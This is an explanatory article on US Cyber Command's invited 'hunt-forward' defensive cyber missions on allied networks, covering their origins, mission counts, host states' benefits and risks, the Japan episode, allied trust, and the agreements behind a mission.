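# Hunt-forward missions and other invited cyber defence operations on foreign networks

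## What is a hunt-forward operation?

In early October 2019, a team from US Cyber Command, which runs the US military's operations in computer networks, arrived in Podgorica, the capital of Montenegro. Paul Nakasone, the general then in charge of Cyber Command, and his senior adviser, Michael Sulmeyer, wrote in *How to Compete in Cyberspace* (2020) that the Montenegrin government had invited the team to investigate signs that hackers had broken into its networks. The team worked from the city's communist-era army headquarters, as Stojanovic (2019) reported for the Associated Press in *US, Montenegro plot cyberwarfare ahead of 2020 elections*.

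A hunt-forward operation is a defensive mission in which U.S. Cyber Command sends a team, at a foreign government's invitation, to look for intruders on that government's networks. The inviting country is called the host state, and the country that supplies the team is called the sending state. Cyber Command's official definition has three parts and comes from *Cyber 101*, a short explainer it published on 15 November 2022.

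The host must request the operation. Its purpose must be defensive, so the team observes and detects malicious activity but does not attack whoever is behind it. Team members sit beside local staff and search the host's own networks for weaknesses, malware and signs of an intruder.

A mission that lacks any of these features is not a hunt-forward operation. Officers who teach a network security course in a foreign capital have an invitation and a defensive purpose, but they do not work on a live network. An operation that disables a hacking group's server may well protect somebody, but the group did not invite it.

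The phrase "strictly defensive" in *Cyber 101* describes what the team does on the host's networks, but the United States also benefits from the missions. U.S. Cyber Command shares what it learns with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Department of Homeland Security and private companies. It justifies the missions to American taxpayers by saying that they expose an adversary's methods before the adversary can use them against the United States. The command's *US, Montenegro work together to defend against malicious cyber actors* (2019) listed insight into threats to both countries' 2020 elections among the gains from the Montenegro mission.

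### Cyber Command and the Cyber National Mission Force

The US military runs its operations through a small number of top-level headquarters called unified combatant commands. Most cover a region of the world, but Cyber Command covers cyberspace. It shares a base at Fort Meade, Maryland, with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*. It began in 2010 under another command and became a unified combatant command itself on 4 May 2018. Warner's *US Cyber Command's First Decade* lists its three main jobs: defending the Pentagon's information systems, supporting other commanders with cyber operations, and defending the country against significant cyberattacks.

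One officer leads both Cyber Command and the NSA. General Joshua Rudd, who now holds both posts, told the Senate that this lets him decide "at the speed of war" (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). It also means that the general who sends a team onto a foreign ministry's network heads an intelligence agency.

Hunt-forward teams all come from one part of U.S. Cyber Command, the Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF). According to the command's *CNMF History*, the force started in January 2014, had 29 teams when it became fully operational in May 2018, and became a command in its own right, still under Cyber Command, in December 2022. By March 2026 it had about 2,000 military, civilian and contract staff in 39 teams, according to *Cyber National Mission Force conducts change of command* (2026), a story on DVIDS, the US military's news service.

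Invited missions are a small part of Cyber Command's work. The command's *Cyber National Mission Force* describes the CNMF's work as offensive, defensive and information operations, so the force that hunts on a friendly government's network also acts against adversaries on the adversaries' own networks. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) gives a total for the whole command, while Rudd counted "more than two dozen" hunt-forward missions that year. If both figures use "mission" in the same sense, which is far from certain, roughly three in every thousand missions were hunt-forward.

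### Hunting, as opposed to waiting for an alarm

Most network defence relies on programs such as antivirus software and intrusion detectors, which compare files and traffic with a list of known threats and alert someone when they find a match. These programs catch a great deal, but they miss intruders who use tools that nobody has listed yet or who just log in with a stolen password.

Threat hunting starts from the assumption that such an intruder may already be inside. The hunter picks one way the intruder could be hiding and works out what traces it would leave. For example, if an intruder has stolen a system administrator's password, the records might show the administrator logging in at three in the morning from a computer she has never used and copying files she doesn't need. The hunter searches the records for that pattern. If it turns up, the hunter checks for an innocent explanation,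 such as travel, and then either follows the trail to other machines or drops the idea and tries the next one.

The work is slow. In 2014 testimony that Warner quotes, General Keith Alexander, Cyber Command's first head, told Congress that intruders now sought a lasting presence on American networks and had to be "located, blocked, and extracted over days, weeks, or even months". A small government with few specialists faces the same problem, probably in a worse form.

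Accounts of what the teams find often refer to malware, which is software written to do harm or give an outsider access, and to indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that suggest an intrusion. An indicator might be an internet address to which infected machines report, or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A program calculates the fingerprint from the file's contents, and identical copies always produce the same string of characters, so a defender in another country can search for the file without ever having seen it. However, an intruder can change the fingerprint by altering the file slightly. Knowledge of how a group behaves once inside a network tends to stay useful for longer, because intruders can change their files more easily than their habits.

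A hunt on one network can therefore help protect many others, because once the hunters publish previously unknown malware, other defenders can scan for it. U.S. Cyber Command says the missions from 2018 to 2022 led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples. It also cites a 2021 operation that yielded eight malicious files. It carried out that operation with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US civilian agency for network defence, after Russian intelligence had tampered with SolarWinds software.

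### Defend forward

Hunt-forward operations and the policy behind them date from 2018. Warner recounts that a 2012 presidential directive had required the US government to take "the least action necessary" against cyber threats outside its own networks, and to prefer defence and law enforcement. Officials hoped that the threat of retaliation would deter serious attacks. This may have worked, but the threat had little effect on steady, lower-level intrusion, as Alexander conceded in 2013.

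The Department of Defense (2018) announced in its new cyber strategy that it would "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", even when the activity fell short of armed conflict. The Pentagon's fact sheet described this as "confronting threats before they reach U.S. networks", a phrase Lawfare highlighted at the time. The previous strategy, from 2015, had told the department only to "be prepared" to defend the country, and War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward* calls the new mission perhaps the most significant difference between the two. Nakasone gave the practical reason in 2020, saying Cyber Command had learned that "defending our military networks requires executing operations outside our military networks" (quoted in Defense One's *How Cyber Command is taking the fight abroad*, 2020).

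A threat's "source" could be the intruder's own computers, a server the intruder rents in a third country, or a friendly government's network where the intruder is practising. Only the last of these has an owner likely to invite the Americans in. Hunt-forward operations take place on such networks, as the invited, defensive part of defend forward. The published summary of the 2018 strategy does not use the phrase "hunt forward", but the visits had already begun. Burke "Ed" Wilson, a Pentagon official, said afterwards that it was the first time US teams had been on networks in Macedonia, Montenegro and Ukraine. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command's midterm election work included trips to Ukraine* connects those trips with preparations for the American midterm elections.

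Uninvited operations look very different. In November 2016, before the policy change, Cyber Command attacked the Islamic State group's media operation. In the attack, called Operation Glowing Symphony, its operators took control of ten accounts and servers the group used to run its propaganda, locked out the administrators and spent the following hours working through a list of further targets. The servers were in many countries. According to Warner, the operation was held up because the command needed White House approval and long negotiations with other US agencies to act against servers outside Iraq and Syria.

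The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) places disrupting hostile hackers and degrading what supports them under "Defend the Nation", but covers hunt-forward operations in the part on allies and partners. The stated aim of these operations is to "illuminate malicious cyber activity" on allies' networks.

The difference matters because of sovereignty, which at its simplest is a state's authority over its territory and what is on it, including servers. Another state's military ordinarily may not work on those servers, even for good reasons, unless the government agrees. Consent is that agreement, and it covers only what the government meant it to cover. A host that gives a visiting team access to its foreign ministry's email system has not also agreed to give it access to tax records. The scope of the invitation is the networks, methods, period and uses of data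 that the host has agreed to. U.S. Cyber Command also uses the term "consent", writing in its review of 2022 that it had sent a team to Ukraine "with the consent of Ukraine".

Press reports often blur the line between hunt-forward missions and other operations. The Associated Press story from Podgorica described a team helping its hosts prepare for attacks, but the headline said the two countries "plot cyberwarfare". More recently, ITPro's *UK military 'hunt forces' look to track down cyber criminals* presented British teams as going abroad to track down criminals physically, although the general in charge had said that they travel to hunt "virtually", and only with the host country's consent. Official sources do this too. The U.S. Army's *Defending Forward*, a story about the same Montenegrin mission, opens by calling cyber warfare a team effort. Rudd's 2026 statement lists hunt-forward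 missions in Latin America and then, in the same paragraph, praises his staff for adding "cyber effects" to the US military operation in Venezuela.

### How many missions

The yearly number of hunt-forward operations roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020, doubled again by 2023, and has risen only a little since. Major General Lorna Mahlock, then commander of the CNMF, said in September 2024 that her force had deployed "maybe 5 times" in 2018 and 22 times in 2023, and that she expected 25 deployments in 2024 (MeriTalk (2024)). Cyber Command counted eleven operations in nine countries in 2020. Rudd put the 2025 total at "more than two dozen".

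General Timothy Haugh, then head of Cyber Command, first disclosed the figure of 22 in Senate testimony in April 2024. Demarest (2024), in *Secretive US cyber force deployed 22 times to aid foreign governments*, called the figure a rare look at a workload that often stays hidden because some hosts prefer to keep the cooperation quiet. The missions went to 17 countries, according to The Record's *22 'hunt forward' missions deployed overseas in 2023, Cyber Command leader says* (2024), so at least one country must have received more than one.

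Running totals are harder to compare. According to SecurityWeek, the command's announced total rose from 28 operations in May 2022 to 55 in late 2023. In between, CyberScoop's *U.S. Cyber Command completes defensive cyber mission in Croatia* lists the Croatian visit as the 35th, and Interfax-Ukraine's *US Cyber National Mission Force dispatches 43 specialists to Ukraine* reports a count of 47 from Mahlock's predecessor, which covered three years rather than the period since 2018. The later totals come from Mahlock, Rudd and two U.S. Cyber Command sources, *About the Cyber National Mission Forces* (2023) and *CNMF Mission Video* (2026).

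| Date of the figure | Missions | Countries | Networks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 28 operations since 2018 | not given | not given | SecurityWeek |
| Undated, after the Croatian mission | 35 operations | 18 | more than 50 | CyberScoop |
| Undated, during the war in Ukraine | 47 operations in three years | 20 | not given | Interfax-Ukraine |
| December 2023 | more than 55 deployments since 2018 | 27 | more than 75 | U.S. Cyber Command |
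| September 2024 | more than 60 deployments since 2018 | 28 | not given | MeriTalk |
| January 2026 (video) | more than 55 deployments since 2018 | 27 | more than 75 | U.S. Cyber Command |
| April 2026 | more than 100 deployments "in recent years" | more than 30 | not given | Rudd |

Officials switch between counting deployments, operations, countries and networks. A team may visit the same country twice or search several networks on one trip, so the 2023 figure of 75 networks cannot be directly compared with the 2026 figure of a hundred deployments.

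The January 2026 row appears to show a sharp fall only because the video caption repeats, word for word, what the CNMF published on 6 December 2023. Rudd's higher total is the one to use, and it roughly adds up: 55 deployments by the end of 2023, the 25 that Mahlock expected for 2024 and two dozen for 2025 come to 104. The count of published malware has a similar problem. It was "more than 90" in the explainer of November 2022 and still "more than 90" when Haugh testified in April 2024, after the busiest year to that date. Either the command released very little malware in between or someone reused the number.

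All of these figures come from Cyber Command. Some host countries never let it name them, so nobody outside the US and host governments can check the totals against a full list of missions.

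## Why do states invite a foreign military team, and why do some hesitate?

A government that invites a hunt-forward team gets skilled people for a few weeks or months, along with their knowledge of the intruders they expect to find. Major General William Hartman, Mahlock's predecessor at the CNMF, described this in a 2023 interview with The Record, *Q&A with Gen. Hartman*. Before a team leaves, it loads its equipment with signatures, which are patterns that scanners use to recognise known malware. It also brings internet addresses the same adversary has used against other countries. If one of those addresses is trying to connect to the host's network, the team knows immediately where to start.

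Hartman's best example comes from the SolarWinds affair. Cyber Command obtained a copy of a compromised server from a US government agency and rebuilt it on a training network, where its staff practised finding the Russian malware. It then received a request to look for Russia's foreign intelligence service on a network in Europe. By Hartman's account, the team found the intruders, advised the host on evicting them, and watched them try and fail to get back in. He did not name the host, which makes the story hard to check.

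Many of the problems the teams find are basic security faults unrelated to spying. Hartman mentioned ports (the numbered openings through which a computer accepts connections) left open and administrator passwords that nobody had changed. A host country with a small technical staff may gain as much from a list of such faults as from the capture of rare malware.

Inviting a foreign team can also serve a political purpose. When an American team came to Montenegro for the second year running, in 2019, US Ambassador Judy Reinke called the work an example of "how the free world works together to spread security", the U.S. Army reported. Montenegro has a little over 600,000 people and had reason to worry about Russia. A visible American presence suggests to voters, and to Russia, that the United States cares what happens to the country's networks.

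The sending state wants to learn about threats to its own networks. Brigadier General Reid Novotny of Cyber Command said in 2023 that "the whole point" is to "learn something on someone else's network" and use it to secure American ones. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Command Finishes its First 'Hunt Forward' Operation in Latin America* quotes both him and Hartman, who said that adversaries often test methods in other countries that they may later use against the United States. Hartman told The Record that these adversaries also tend to behave more aggressively towards their neighbours than towards America. A team working in a neighbour's ministry may therefore see a tool months before it reaches an American network, or see one that would never have reached an American network.

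The missions also train the force. Hartman said that about half of a typical team had been on an earlier mission. A team on a 60-day operation used to "get really smart at about day 50", he said, but by 2023 that took a couple of weeks.

American interests also affect who gets help. Hartman wanted missions to start from intelligence that an adversary threatening the United States was also threatening the partner. A country whose main problem is a local criminal gang, or a hostile neighbour with no interest in America, has a weaker claim to a team, even if it badly needs help.

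### From the host's network to the public

If the team finds a program that nobody can account for, the analysts first have to decide whether it is harmful and, if so, how to find more copies. The host benefits straight away because its own staff can remove the program.

If the file needs closer study, the team can send a copy to the United States, where specialists take it apart and send back more precise information. Hartman said the teams take malware and other indicators of compromise home only with the partner's permission. Once Cyber Command shares the copy, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security can look for the same program on American networks.

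Private companies benefit next. A large security company may have sensors on millions of machines, so with a single malicious file from a foreign ministry it can search all of them for the same malware. This makes its customers safer and improves its product, and the company doesn't have to send anyone abroad.

Finally, Cyber Command may publish the sample. It has uploaded foreign governments' malware to VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file and see which antivirus products recognise it. Defenders everywhere can then use the sample, including those in countries that would never let an American team onto their networks. The intruders can also see that somebody has caught their tool, and they have to alter or replace it.

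In a 2020 essay reposted by the PIR Center, a Russian policy institute, Nakasone and Sulmeyer claimed that the missions' net effect had been "the mass inoculation of millions of systems". This overstates the benefit, because an update that reaches a million machines helps only the ones the malware would otherwise have hit. But an update requires very few resources, so it is worthwhile even if it stops only a few attacks.

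A government may have reasons to delay publishing its findings. An intelligence service, for example, may want to keep watching an intruder who doesn't know they have been noticed. Major General Aymeric Bonnemaison, then head of France's cyber defence command, told a hearing in the lower house of the French parliament in December 2022 that states had tended to keep such information to themselves, sometimes to reuse it later. He thought the war in Ukraine had pushed them towards publishing quickly so that other countries could protect themselves (Assemblée nationale, *Audition du général de division Aymeric Bonnemaison, commandant de la cyberdéfense*, 2022).

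The malware samples that U.S. Cyber Command counted as public by the end of 2022 average roughly three or four per mission. This doesn't show how many more the teams took home and didn't release. The host bears the same risks whether or not samples are shared, but outsiders benefit only from those that are.

### What the host puts at risk

To find an intruder, a visiting team has to learn how the network fits together. In a standard mission, Hartman said, a small advance party meets the host, collects a copy of its network diagrams and gets access to some data. The party then flies home to plan, and the full team comes later with its equipment. By the end of the hunt, the team also knows where the network was vulnerable. A hostile intelligence service might spend months trying to gather the same information.

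The host has to trust the visitors to use what they learn about its networks only for defence. That is harder when the team's commander also runs the NSA, whose job includes spying on foreign governments. Hartman's force works from the NSA's campus and draws on its information about adversaries. These ties are a large part of why the team is good at finding Russian hackers, but they might also make an ally wonder what else the team shares with the NSA.

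In the closed hearing, Bonnemaison called the American policy "relatively aggressive" because it gives the Americans access to the networks of countries that ask for help. He described it as a form of entryism, which means gaining influence by working inside somebody else's organisation. He also said that the policy had greatly helped Ukraine and reassured several countries in eastern Europe.

Tom Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, later summarised General Bonnemaison's concern as American intelligence gathering (*NATO's Cyber Approach Needs Change*, 2026). Bonnemaison's remark was about access and influence, so Uren's version is an inference, though a natural one. France also had a stake, since Bonnemaison wanted European countries to send teams to one another, partly to stop the Americans from filling the gap.

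An announced visit may provoke the adversary. On 10 August 2023, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs likened accepting American cyber forces to "inviting a wolf into their house" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on US Cyber Espionage Targeting Japan*, 2023). The spokesperson said that such deployments near China were no different in nature from deploying intermediate-range missiles there and could easily lead to miscalculation. The spokesperson also warned that a host risks unknowingly becoming a springboard for American attacks on China.

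China is accused of many of these intrusions, and the same statement dismissed reports of Chinese hackers as American disinformation. The missile comparison is a poor fit for a team that searches a ministry's computers at the ministry's request. But Beijing cannot easily verify that the team does only that, and a government considering an invitation has to deal with China's reaction whether or not the comparison is fair.

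It is unclear how often such a reaction leads to anything worse. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, found no evidence that persistent engagement, the wider American practice of constantly contesting adversaries online, had contributed to significant instability in cyberspace, though it reported that critics feared the practice was very risky. The host can lower the risk of provocation by keeping the visit quiet, but it then loses most of the public reassurance.

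A host can also come to depend on the visiting team, a risk that builds more slowly than the others. The sending state decides when its team leaves, and may withdraw it just when the host needs it most. Cyber Command ordered its team out of Ukraine in late February 2022, as the invasion approached. Hartman recalled getting calls from his own people asking to stay, but none from the Ukrainians. The Americans kept helping by exchanging information with Kyiv remotely, but their on-site support ended. No host could reasonably expect another country to keep its specialists in a capital that might soon be attacked.

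Bonnemaison worried that it would be "complicated" to make the Americans leave countries near Russia once they had settled in. A host may have the right to end a visit but still find it awkward to do so if it has no other source of help and does not want to offend its main protector.

### Japan, 2020–2023

Japan is the best-documented case of an ally that needed help but hesitated to accept a team. The account comes from a Washington Post investigation of 7 August 2023, which Stars and Stripes (2023) republished. The Post spoke to a dozen current and former US and Japanese officials, who all asked not to be named.

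In the autumn of 2020, according to the Post, the NSA discovered that Chinese military hackers had deep and lasting access to Japan's classified defence networks. They seemed to want anything they could get, including military plans and assessments of Japan's weaknesses. Nakasone and Matthew Pottinger, then US deputy national security adviser, flew to Tokyo and briefed the defence minister, who arranged for them to warn the prime minister. The Japanese said they would look into it. In early 2021 the new US administration found that the Chinese were still in the networks.

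Cyber Command then offered to send a team to help work out how far the intrusion had spread and begin removing the malware. The Japanese "were uncomfortable having another country's military on their networks," a former US military official told the Post. As a compromise, the two governments agreed that Japanese commercial firms would assess the weaknesses, and a joint team from the NSA and Cyber Command would review the results and advise on how to close the gaps.

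This kept Americans from working directly on the networks, but they still learned where the weak points were because they reviewed the firms' findings. The compromise therefore did little to limit American knowledge of Japan's networks. It makes more sense as a response to the worry that foreign soldiers would work on Japan's most sensitive systems and might change or copy things from them.

The arrangement also seems to have been slow. In the autumn of 2021 Washington obtained new information that the breach was serious and that Japan had made little progress in closing it. It is unclear whether an American team would have done better, because Japan's difficulties had other causes, including an entrenched bureaucracy.

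That November Anne Neuberger, the White House official responsible for cybersecurity, flew to Tokyo with a few colleagues. To protect American sources, she could not explain how the United States knew about the Chinese intrusion, and one obvious explanation was that American spies were inside the same networks. She tried to reassure her hosts indirectly that they were not. According to the Post, her hosts remained suspicious. They had some reason to be, since WikiLeaks had published evidence in 2015 that the NSA spied on 35 targets in Japan, including cabinet members. Joe Biden, then vice president, had telephoned Prime Minister Shinzo Abe to apologise for the trouble.

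"We were asking for an unprecedented level of access to their systems," one person familiar with the matter said, adding that any sovereign country would be cautious. The two governments had no history of handling such a sensitive intelligence threat together, and an alliance that covers missiles and bases does not automatically allow one ally to inspect the other's defence ministry computers.

Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno said on 8 August 2023 that the Japanese government had not confirmed any leak of confidential information from the defence ministry, and he declined to say whether the Post's report was true. Arab News Japan called this a denial, while Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Japan could not confirm a leak, which is closer to what he said. Defence Minister Yasukazu Hamada said much the same, according to Newswav's *Japan refuses to confirm if China hacked its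 defence networks*. Both statements are compatible with the Post's report, because an intruder can read files for months without leaving proof that any of them left the network. Reuters (2023) reported that the Pentagon said on the same day that it was confident about sharing intelligence with Japan.

The evidence for Tokyo's unease therefore comes from anonymous American sources. It is believable because a government that was happy to have foreign troops on its networks would have had little need for the compromise of hiring private firms. Japan also built up its own defences, which the United States pushed for. It set up a cyber command, planned to spend $7 billion on cybersecurity over five years and announced that its military cyber force would grow fourfold, to 4,000 people. Japan was free to turn the team down, but Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had indicated that weak networks could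 slow the sharing of military data.

### Does defend forward damage allies' trust?

The best-known academic criticism concerns uninvited American operations. In *Cyber Command's Strategy Risks Friction With Allies*, Smeets (2019) argued that the debate about escalation between the United States and its adversaries was worth continuing, but that commentators had so far ignored how Cyber Command's "defend forward" strategy would affect America's allies, especially those outside the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

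Smeets's argument depends on how the US military divides up cyberspace. It calls the networks it protects "blue", those an adversary owns or controls "red", and everything else "grey". A server in the Netherlands that Russian military intelligence controls therefore counts as red, even though it is in an allied country, so a promise to act only in red space would do little to reassure the Dutch. Smeets cites one known precedent, in which Cyber Command wiped Islamic State propaganda from a server in Germany. The Americans gave Berlin some kind of notice but did not ask for its consent, and the Germans were annoyed.

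Smeets expected more such cases, because Cyber Command wanted to act quickly and everywhere, and talks with an ally can take weeks. He also saw that Russia could exploit this. If it can choose where to rent its servers, it has a good reason to pick US allies that object to American operations on their soil, because every attempt to remove the Russians would then start a dispute between the United States and an ally.

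This is not an argument against hunt-forward operations. Smeets accepted that the United States could keep building partnerships with countries that lack the capacity to defend themselves and do not mind its presence. But the same commander oversees both activities, and the damage from one may spread to the other. A host consents on the understanding that the visiting team will stay within the agreed terms. It has less reason to rely on that understanding if the same command has acted on another ally's territory without asking.

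Lawfare later published a proposal for a memorandum among allies on offensive cyber operations, to reduce discord and make each side's conduct more transparent. Such an agreement is still needed. According to the Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations*, the US strategy of March 2026 treats such operations as a routine tool of policy. Three months later, after a conference in Estonia, Uren wrote that some NATO countries do not trust the Americans with their sensitive networks. He did not name the countries, but he proposed that the more capable allies run their own hunt-forward missions, as Britain had already done.

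Defenders of the American approach can point out that allies are moving towards similar strategies. A commentary in CyberScoop listed Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Canada among them. This shows that these countries find the ideas useful, but it is weaker evidence that they want American teams on their networks, as Japan's inclusion illustrates. A country may copy the strategy precisely so that it can do the work itself.

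### The replies, and what repeat invitations prove

Hartman answered the suspicion of spying mostly by describing how the teams work. They bring unclassified equipment and connect it only under an agreement with the host. Where possible, Americans and local staff investigate each case together, and on the missions he visited, about half the people in the room were from the host's side. The Americans recommend changes, but the host makes them on its own network. The teams take malware out of the country only with permission.

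These arrangements would make some kinds of misconduct harder. A visitor who wanted to plant a hidden program would have to do it next to a local colleague, on a network where the local staff make the changes. The arrangements offer less protection against a visitor remembering what she saw, or reusing data for another purpose after the host had agreed to release it. Unclassified equipment can also collect sensitive information. The protection also depends on the host having staff skilled enough to notice when something is wrong, and a government that asks for help is likely to lack them.

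Defenders of these missions can also point out that host governments have asked the American teams back after seeing them work, though they were free to stop asking. The mission that began in Ukraine in December 2021 was the fourth there, and Hartman said the trust built during the earlier visits let the team move quickly.

Repeat invitations are good evidence that hosts found the visits worthwhile. A host that had caught a team stealing files would probably not invite it again, and one that had learned nothing useful would have little reason to go to the trouble.

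Invitations are much weaker evidence that no spying took place. Competent spying goes unnoticed, so a host that was spied on without knowing it would behave the same way as one that was not. A government threatened by Russia might even suspect its guests and invite them anyway, because it fears Russia more than the United States. Ukraine's choice in 2021, made as Russian troops massed on its border, is therefore of little use in judging what Japan or France should conclude.

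The public record also does not include states that declined an offer. Public totals count the missions that took place, and Japan's decision became known only because officials talked to a newspaper three years after the discovery. Without a count of refused offers, it is unclear whether Japan's decision was unusual.

A return visit also does not show that the previous one left the host better able to defend itself. It may mean that the partnership is working and both sides want to build on it, as Hartman described in Ukraine, but it may equally mean that the host still cannot do the job alone. To tell which, one would need to know whether local staff fix the weaknesses the team pointed out and find the next intruder themselves between visits.

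## How is an invitation negotiated and recorded?

A hunt-forward operation usually takes months to arrange. According to The Record's *Ukraine says joint mission with US derailed Moscow’s cyberattacks*, embassies and lawyers negotiate which networks the team may search, how it may search them and how the two sides will work together. No government appears to have released a signed hunt-forward agreement, so outsiders have to infer the terms from officials' descriptions of the missions and from the American rules on agreements with foreign governments.

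### From the request to the closing ceremony

Cyber Command calls the missions "partner-requested", but the idea can come from either side. In Japan's case the Americans offered first. George Dubynski, a deputy minister in Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, went to Washington in the months before the Russian invasion to ask for teams, and Cyber Command said it could help. The Americans may sometimes know from their own intelligence, before a country's government does, that the country has a reason to ask.

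The US embassy normally handles the early talks. All official contact with a foreign government ordinarily runs through the diplomatic mission, according to the State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of the manual for American diplomats. Several offices in Washington also have a say. Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a standard framework for hunt-forward operations by April 2021, in a provision printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The framework had to divide the work among Cyber Command, the Pentagon's policy office, the regional military commands and the embassies, and to cover how much cooperation a partner must offer and which agreements the Americans need before a team leaves. It does not appear to be public.

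It is harder to tell who acts for the host. Nine Ukrainian agencies share responsibility for cybersecurity. Dubynski's ministry settled the scope of the mission, but many of the local specialists came from the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the country's main intelligence and security agency. The Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) mentions neither body when it describes who worked with the Americans. It refers instead to "Ukrainian Cyber Command personnel", even though Dubynski told The Record that Ukraine's big mistake had been not creating a dedicated cyber force.

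Lithuania also involved more than one ministry. Its deputy defence minister, Margiris Abukevičius, spoke at the closing ceremony of the first mission there in 2022. On the second mission, the Americans worked with the Interior Ministry's information technology department, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Building Resilience* (2023).

Officially, the host chooses the networks, though in practice the choice is probably closer to a negotiation. U.S. Cyber Command said after the first Lithuanian mission that its teams hunt on networks "of the host nation's choosing", and after the second that the partner had identified and prioritised them. But the Americans may know which ministries an adversary has attacked elsewhere, and they have little reason to send a team to a network that none of their adversaries would want to enter.

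The advance party visits next, so the host hands over some of its most sensitive information before the detailed mission plan exists. A careful host would want rules on storing and sharing that information in place before the visit, even if the rest of the agreement is unfinished.

On the American side, the CNMF commander approves the mission. Hartman told The Record that he received a briefing on each one, with a chart of the people going, and always asked how many had done it before. Nobody has publicly described how a host government makes the equivalent decision, which might fall to a minister, a security council or the head of a single agency. Once both sides agree, the full team travels and connects its equipment.

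Little is public about how a mission closes. Lithuania held a ceremony, but no official has described a closing report. The team tells the host about weaknesses as it finds them, and Hartman hoped that the host would fix them before the Americans left. Congress required the Pentagon's framework to include measures of each operation, such as the value of the malware found and the prospects for working with the partner again. The Americans presumably write some kind of assessment, then, but it is unclear whether the host receives a copy. A host should ask for one, because otherwise its only record of what the visitors found may be its own staff's notes.

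### Thirty days in 2021

Dubynski and Cyber Command agreed the scope of the Ukrainian mission in 30 days. In late October 2021, he had noticed that Russian hackers he was tracking were changing their nicknames and leaving their usual chat rooms, and he took this as a sign of coming attacks. The first Americans were in Kyiv by early December.

The threat of invasion gave both governments a reason to hurry, and the three earlier missions made it easier to move quickly. Neither government has listed what carried over from those missions, but the two sides had probably already settled the legal position of the visiting personnel, the handling of malware and the way mixed teams would work. They had little reason to reopen those questions with Russian troops on the border. They would still have needed to decide on the networks, the dates and the size of the team.

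The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023) bars US agencies from concluding a binding international agreement without first consulting the State Department, which aims to finish most consultations within 30 days. This step alone could have taken as long as the whole Ukrainian negotiation. The comparison is rough because these rules date from after the mission, but it suggests that the two sides either relied on existing agreements or used something less formal than a new binding one.

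The Americans' December trip was planned as the advance visit, and the team's families expected them home in about ten days. As soon as they arrived, the officer in charge, a Marine major, decided that the plan no longer suited the situation and phoned for the rest of the team. The Americans began with three networks. After destructive attacks hit other Ukrainian systems in January, they also took on the task of helping to analyse the malware, and they needed Ukrainian approval to take it home.

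The 30-day agreement therefore covered enough to start work, and the two governments extended it as events required. It is not publicly known who approved the additions for Ukraine or whether anyone wrote them down at the time. A host in a similar position could protect itself by naming one official who can approve changes and keeping a dated list of what was approved. Otherwise, after a few hectic weeks, the two sides may disagree in good faith about what the host allowed.

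### The papers behind a mission

Several documents may apply to the same mission, and each answers a different question.

A status-of-forces agreement sets the legal status of one state's military personnel on another's territory. It most often settles which country may prosecute a visiting soldier accused of a crime, according to the US Congressional Research Service's 2012 guide, *Status of Forces Agreement (SOFA)*. It may also cover uniforms, taxes and customs. These details matter to a hunt team. The operators who went to Kyiv, for example, wore civilian clothes, took commercial flights and carried their specialised computers as hand luggage.

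Many hosts already have such an agreement with the United States. One agreement covers all NATO members, including Lithuania and Montenegro. By 2012 it also applied to 24 other countries through NATO's Partnership for Peace, a cooperation programme that includes Ukraine. With other hosts, a one-page agreement may be enough. In 1998 the United States and Bangladesh exchanged notes covering a single military exercise in five clauses. A similar one-page agreement with Botswana covers exercises, training, humanitarian assistance and "other activities which may be agreed upon by our two governments", which could plausibly include a hunt. Some agreements simply give visiting personnel the same status as the embassy's administrative and technical staff, who are immune from local criminal prosecution.

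A status-of-forces agreement generally doesn't authorise particular missions, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a team needs separate permission to search a network. An American sergeant's legal status in Lithuania is settled when she arrives, but she still needs Lithuania's agreement before she opens the Interior Ministry's records.

That permission has to come from an arrangement for the mission itself. Hartman said the team installs its equipment "based on an agreement with that partner", which confirms that an agreement exists but not what form it takes. It could be a memorandum signed by two defence officials, an annex to a broader agreement on military cooperation, or an exchange of letters in which one government proposes terms and the other accepts them in reply.

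The Department of the Air Force (2026) issued guidance in May 2026 that gives some idea of the Pentagon's internal process. The guidance applies to the Air Force and Space Force rather than to Cyber Command, but it carries out a Pentagon-wide instruction. Officials must get approval from the Pentagon's chief information officer before they negotiate an agreement on defensive cyber operations. A lawyer has to identify the legal authority for each obligation the United States would take on. If the agreement covers signals intelligence, the director of the NSA, who also runs Cyber Command, must approve it too.

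The Air Force also requires its negotiators to keep a file on how they reached each agreement and to retain it for at least ten years. If Cyber Command does something similar, there may be a full account of what each host asked for and what the Americans refused, though outsiders cannot read it.

Country clearance is the US ambassador's permission for American officials to enter the country on official business. According to the State Department, all US government personnel need it, and the ambassador may refuse it or attach conditions. An ambassador who expects a mission to cause a diplomatic row can therefore try to stop or limit it. The department's manual leaves forces under a regional military commander outside the embassy's structure, but Cyber Command is not a regional command, so that exception doesn't obviously cover its teams. Clearance is an internal American decision, which the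 host doesn't sign and cannot treat as a record of its own consent.

Finally, the body that owns the network may have to agree. This is easy if the owner is the ministry that asked for help, but harder if a defence ministry invites the team and the suspicious traffic is coming from a state electricity company, or if a private contractor runs the ministry's email. The government may then need the company's permission or a law that lets it require access. The Cyber National Mission Force wrote only that the Ukrainian government had given the team access to "multiple networks", without naming the owners or saying whether they could have refused.

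### Binding agreements and non-binding ones

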